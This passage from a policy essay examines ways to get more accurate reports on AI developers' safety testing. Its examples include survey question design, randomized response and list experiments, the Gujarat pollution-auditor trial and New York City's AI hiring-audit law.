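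The wording on board committees is even looser, because a company that aims to hold a meeting but never does has arguably kept its promise. OpenAI may be closest to meeting the auditor deadline, since it has already presented its embedded assessments as part of its response to the accord. If it counts those assessments as audits, its auditors will include one organization that accepts no payment and another that is publicly disputing how much it is allowed to examine.

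## Ways to get more accurate reports

Embedded assessors are scarce, and companies can take months to agree on what the assessors may see. Researchers and regulators can improve many reports sooner and at much lower cost by changing the questions they ask.

### Asking about the last release

Respondents asked about their usual practice can answer honestly without mentioning exceptions. Suppose each of 100 teams tests 70% of its releases. All 100 can truthfully say they usually test, but only about 70 can truthfully say they tested their latest release.

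"Do you test your models for dangerous capabilities before release?" could become five questions with answers that somebody could check:

1. What was the last model that your company released to the public before June 1, and on what date did it do so?
2. Before that date, did anyone measure how well the model could carry out cyberattacks, using a version that did not refuse such tasks?
3. On what date did the last of those tests finish?
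4. What are the title and date of the document that records the results?
5. Did any result lead the company to delay or change the release?

A survey question about a safety test should ask for the test's date and a document that records it. Falsely answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question takes no effort, but a respondent would have to invent these details. The question should also define the test, so that a company can't count an afternoon of casually prompting a model that refuses every request. The form should offer "don't know" and "not willing to say" as separate answers, because not knowing is a different problem from refusing to disclose.

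A company's latest release may be unusual, and a company that expects to be asked about it can take extra care with that one model. Asking about a release picked at random from the past year avoids this. Narrow questions can also miss good tests that don't fit their definitions.

Asking for documents reduces false claims but also excludes some true ones. In the example of 100 teams, 40 run a test, but a survey that everyone answers gives a figure of 56%. Suppose asking for the test report cuts false claims from 30% to 5% of the teams that don't test, but only 75% of the teams that do test can find their report. The survey would then count 30 true claims and three false ones. The total of 33% is too low, but 91% of the teams that claim to test do so, compared with 68% before.

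The answer options also affect how much embarrassing behavior people admit to. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, asked 133 people at a conference of behavioral researchers about 25 dubious practices, such as dropping inconvenient data. Those who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to an average of 3.8 practices, compared with 6.0 among those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently". Some people who had done something once or twice apparently chose "no" when the only alternative was "yes". Asking AI developers how many times in the past year they released a model before its tests had finished would therefore probably bring more admissions than asking whether they have ever done so.

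### Starting from a list

Researchers who start from a list of everyone they want to study, instead of advertising a survey online, can draw names at random and count the refusals. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, did this with Mississippi's public record of who had voted in a 2011 election. Their response rate was only 5.3%, but the list let them measure nonresponse and adjust for differences in age, sex and party.

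A survey of AI developers could start from a list of everyone who had permission to change a model's code in the month before its release. The company would have to supply the names and could leave some out, so the researchers would want to compare the total with another record, such as the number of active accounts. A list of companies is easier to assemble because outsiders can see which ones have released a large model.

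Small groups need particular care in surveys. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women was 1% in one set of results and 6% in another, although the surveys agreed about the white majority. Safety staff are a similarly small part of the AI workforce, so a survey that represents programmers well could still misrepresent safety staff.

### Randomized response

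Some people will lie even when asked a clear question, because they could lose their jobs for answering truthfully. Indirect questioning protects them by making it impossible to tell what any one person has admitted.

Stanley Warner proposed the oldest such method, randomized response, in 1965. Suppose each employee privately draws one of ten cards. Seven cards read "I have approved a release before its safety tests finished", and three read "I have never approved a release before its safety tests finished". The employee says only whether the statement on the card is true. Because the researcher never sees the card, they can't be sure from the answer whether that employee has approved such a release.

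The researcher does know the odds. Let *p* be the probability of drawing the sensitive statement, *t* the true share of employees it applies to, and *y* the share who say "yes". The "yes" answers come from people with something to admit who drew the sensitive statement and from everyone else who drew its opposite:

*y* = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for the true share gives

*t* = (*y* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

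With *p* = 0.7 and 46% answering "yes", the true share is 0.16 / 0.4, or 40%. The method reveals little about any individual. If the boss overhears a "yes", the chance that this employee approved an early release rises only from 40% to 61%.

But the cards add a lot of noise. With 300 respondents, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 5.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 6.5 times as many people. Replacing some of the opposite statements with sensitive ones would reduce the noise but give respondents less protection.

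### List experiments

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly splits the employees into two groups. The first group gets a list of four ordinary statements, such as "I worked on a weekend last month" and "I have trained a new colleague". The second group gets the same four statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, the difference of 0.2 means the sensitive statement applies to about 20% of employees.

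The method fails to protect anyone who answers "five", since all the statements must then be true. Researchers therefore try to choose ordinary statements that rarely all apply to the same person. For example, Rosenfeld and colleagues paired paying dues to a union with giving money to the conservative Tea Party movement. List experiments are also noisy. With 150 employees in each group and typical variation in the counts (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points, more than the 20% the experiment is supposed to measure.

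### A test against real votes

Researchers can rarely tell whether indirect methods give more accurate answers, because they have no true figure to compare with. A Mississippi vote in November 2011 provided one. The vote was on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In a poll taken the day before, only 44% of likely voters said they would oppose it, but 57.6% voted against it. Many opponents were apparently unwilling to tell a pollster so in a conservative state.

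Rosenfeld and colleagues later telephoned 2,655 people in 19 counties who had voted in that election, and asked about the amendment directly and indirectly. They compared the answers with each county's official result. The indirect methods were randomized response, a list experiment and an endorsement experiment. In the endorsement experiment, people rated the governor, and half of them were first told that he had campaigned for the amendment. Lower ratings from that half would suggest opposition to the amendment.

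| Method | Average error in the "no" vote | Gave no answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 25 points too low | 19.4% |
| List experiment | 18 points too low | about 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 3 points too high | under 1% |
| Randomized response | 1.5 points too high | 13.3% |

The randomized response question used a coin instead of cards. Respondents said "yes" if the coin landed on heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes". Half of them should have thrown heads, so the share who had voted for the amendment was 2 × 68.5% − 100%, or 37%. That implies 63% had voted against it, close to the official 65.3%. Among people who stated a vote when asked directly, only 40% said they had voted against it.

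Luck may explain part of this impressive result. When interviewers asked how an earlier practice toss had landed, 65% of those who replied said "heads", so some people had probably not tossed a coin or had misreported the result. If the same share skipped the toss that counted and just said "yes", the estimate of the "no" vote falls to about 55%, which is still much more accurate than the estimate from the direct question. Statistical checks suggested that adding the sensitive item changed how people answered the rest of the list, which may be why the list experiment did poorly.

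The researchers chose counties where they expected many people to hide their vote, so 25 points is not a typical error for a direct question. The Mississippi result is therefore a better guide to questions like "Did you skip a required safety test?" than to milder ones. Engineers may also follow the coin-flip instructions better than the average voter, since people without a college degree reported heads somewhat more often.

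### Rewarding honest answers

John and colleagues emailed a survey about ten questionable research practices to 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. Everyone's participation earned money for charity. To encourage honesty, the researchers told some respondents that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by an algorithm called the Bayesian truth serum.

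Each person reports their own behavior and predicts how others will answer, and the algorithm gives an answer a high score if it is more common than people predicted. If respondents expect 20% to admit something and 30% do, an admission scores the logarithm of 0.30/0.20, or +0.41, and a denial scores the logarithm of 0.70/0.80, or −0.13. The algorithm can't detect individual lies, but people tend to think that their own behavior is more common than others believe, so they should expect the truth to score best. The psychologists received only a link to the published method, not these details, so the effect depended on their believing that dishonesty would reduce the donation.

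| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as if predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive had little effect on admissions of practices that psychologists considered acceptable and more effect on admissions of those they found harder to defend. Because the researchers compared ten practices, only the increases for stopping data collection early and for presenting unexpected findings as predicted are clearly larger than chance would produce. Admissions of falsifying data nearly tripled, but so few people admitted it that the increase could be due to chance.

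The psychologists in the survey also guessed what share of colleagues who had done something would admit it, which made it possible to adjust for those who stayed silent. If 20% admit to skipping a test and people think that only half of those who skipped it would say so, the implied true share is 40%. By averaging several such estimates, John and colleagues concluded that nearly one in ten research psychologists had introduced false data into the scientific record. That figure is much less certain than the admissions, because people can be badly wrong about their colleagues, as the surveys of students' AI use suggest.

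### Why this works for staff and not for nine companies

Indirect questions could be useful inside a large AI company. A board or regulator could survey 1,000 employees with Warner's cards and estimate, to within about 8 percentage points, what share had approved a release too early. The questions should be about each employee's own conduct, because asking 200 people whether the same model skipped a test only yields 200 opinions about one event.

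The nine companies in the AI Safety Index are far too few for indirect methods such as Warner's cards. Each additional "yes" would raise the estimate by 28 percentage points. Four "yes" answers would give an estimate of 36%, five would give 64%, and two would give −19%, which is impossible. Adding another 50 companies would not help much, since the public wants to know which companies skip tests, and indirect methods work by hiding that.

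Indirect questions are also meant to protect nervous individuals, whereas a company has lawyers who can read the question, work out which answer is safest, and decline to draw a card. Blair and colleagues describe the choice between direct and indirect questions as a trade-off between bias and noise, but with nine companies, indirect questions add so much noise that there is nothing to gain. Only records, inspections and repeated tests can show what a particular company did.

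Even among staff, these methods correct only deliberate misreporting. They can't correct the answer of an employee who mistakenly believes that a test environment is offline, and they do little about people who never open the survey.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentive to please the companies that pay them involved factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

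Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories. The other half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The changes applied for two years, 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 per factory, compared with the $480 or so that factories in the other group paid.
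- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated the auditors' measurements at factories under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. A typical audit cost less than proper measurements would have, so some auditors probably invented their numbers.

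Across all pollutants, readings in the auditors' reports were 29 percentage points more likely to be within the limits than the engineers' readings. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, eliminating about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

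Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research center that several of the economists belong to, gives this as a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but the paper found a clear reduction only in water pollution. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

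Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state.

### What may not carry over to AI

The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how well any one of them works alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. But Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would achieve much without repeat measurements. They also doubt that repeat measurements would achieve much without random assignment, because a lenient auditor would still attract more clients. A law that copies only one of the changes may therefore improve reports less than the trial did.

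Repeating the measurements was simple in Gujarat because everyone agreed on how to measure the particles from a chimney. AI test results depend heavily on elicitation, which is how the assessor draws out a model's abilities, so a low score might mean that the assessor was lenient, unskilled or unlucky. AI is easier to retest in one way, because a company can store an exact copy of a model for a second team, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

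Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the trial, but few organizations can assess a frontier model, and they specialize in different risks. An assessor needs time to learn a company's systems, so assignments might have to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work such as financial auditing.

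Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off power or water to about one factory in ten. No AI regulator has a comparable record, and a fine of up to $1 million would matter much less to a frontier developer than losing power does to a textile mill. More accurate audits could reveal dangerous practices to the public without getting developers to change them.

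The trial still gives reason to doubt weaker reforms, because Gujarat's original safeguards had not prevented false reports. Under the coming Illinois law, developers will still hire and pay their auditors, so even an auditor paid a flat fee can lose next year's contract.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has required AI audits for longer than anywhere else. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants.

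For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and applicant notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

Even a careful search of websites can't show whether the 95% of employers with no published audit broke the law. An employer that doesn't use a covered tool has nothing to publish, and each employer decides for itself whether its tools are covered. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) cites this discretion as a reason for the law's limited effect. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that published an audit did.

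The city could reduce this uncertainty by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a signed statement of what hiring software it uses and whether the law covers that software. Failing to file would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors could compare the statements with software vendors' customer lists. The drawback is that thousands of employers that use no such tools would also have to file.

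In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how well New York City was enforcing Local Law 144. His staff examined 32 companies that the city's consumer and worker protection department had also reviewed. They found 17 instances of possible noncompliance where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Both reviews covered the same companies, so a difference in samples can't explain the gap. The 17 cases were only possible violations, but the department apparently hadn't looked hard enough to notice them.

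DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints. A statement about the review, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post their audits. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

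The city has a similar problem with its own agencies. A later state audit, covered by City & State (2026), found that the city relies on those agencies to self-report the AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean the agencies now report their tools more thoroughly, or just that they use more AI.

Even a published audit can hide a problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave it largely to the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The published statistics compare how often a tool favors different groups, and combining data from different jobs can hide imbalances. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 40 men and 20 women for the first job, and 20 men and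 40 women for the second. Each job has a two-to-one imbalance, but the combined figures show 60 men and 60 women, which looks fair. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* warns that the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to combine data in this way, even across employers.

A frontier developer could report a low average rate of misbehavior across its models even if one of them misbehaved often. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) could study New York's bias audits as a group because the law requires employers to publish them. An AI law that kept audit reports confidential would prevent that kind of outside check.

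### Matching the remedy to the error

No single reform would correct every kind of error in frontier developers' reports, and each has a cost.

| Source of error | Remedy | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanting to look good | Randomized response for staff, documents from companies | Large samples, and honest teams with poor records look worse |
| Misjudging one's own behavior | Logs and dates instead of estimates | Engineers' time and privacy |
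| Endorsing a practice without following it | Questions about one randomly chosen release | May miss rare failures |
| Vague wording | Definitions, tested on a few respondents first | Longer forms that miss unusual but good practices |
| Not knowing what other teams do | Separate questions for the team that did each task | More staff involved, and slower answers |
| Nonresponse | A complete list of staff or companies, and required filings | New laws, and paperwork for companies with little to report |
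| Auditors who depend on their clients | Outside assignment, central payment and repeat tests | Security risks, and a shortage of assessors |

Rewording the questions is the easiest of these changes. The Future of Life Institute could ask for dates and document titles in its next questionnaire without anyone's permission. Some companies might stop answering, but a refusal to give the date of a test would be more informative than another general assurance.

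Additional money would probably be best spent on repeat tests. If a second team repeats each of an assessor's tests with a probability of 20%, as in Gujarat, an assessor who falsifies one result has an 80% chance that the test won't be repeated, but one who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none of them will be. The second team would need the same stored model and tools and a record of the number of attempts, which companies could routinely keep.

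Having an outside body assign assessors is harder to arrange. A public body could collect a fee from every frontier developer, pay the assessors and decide which developer each one assesses. Developers could fairly object to admitting strangers to their most sensitive systems, so they could keep the right to reject an assessor on security grounds if they published each rejection. The public body could come under political pressure, especially if the government were also a large customer of the companies. Until there are more qualified assessors, it might be more practical to let companies choose their main assessor and have the public body choose the team that repeats the tests.

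Penalties also need to make confessing cheaper than staying silent. Suppose a company discovers a violation and has a 30% chance of getting caught if it says nothing. If the fine is $1 million either way, confessing costs $1 million and silence costs $300,000 on average. If the fine for getting caught rises to $5 million, silence costs $1.5 million on average, and confessing becomes cheaper. In general, the fine for confessing has to be smaller than the fine for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. California's maximum of $1 million per violation leaves little room for such a difference, and a large discount for confessing would let some companies pay very little for serious failures.
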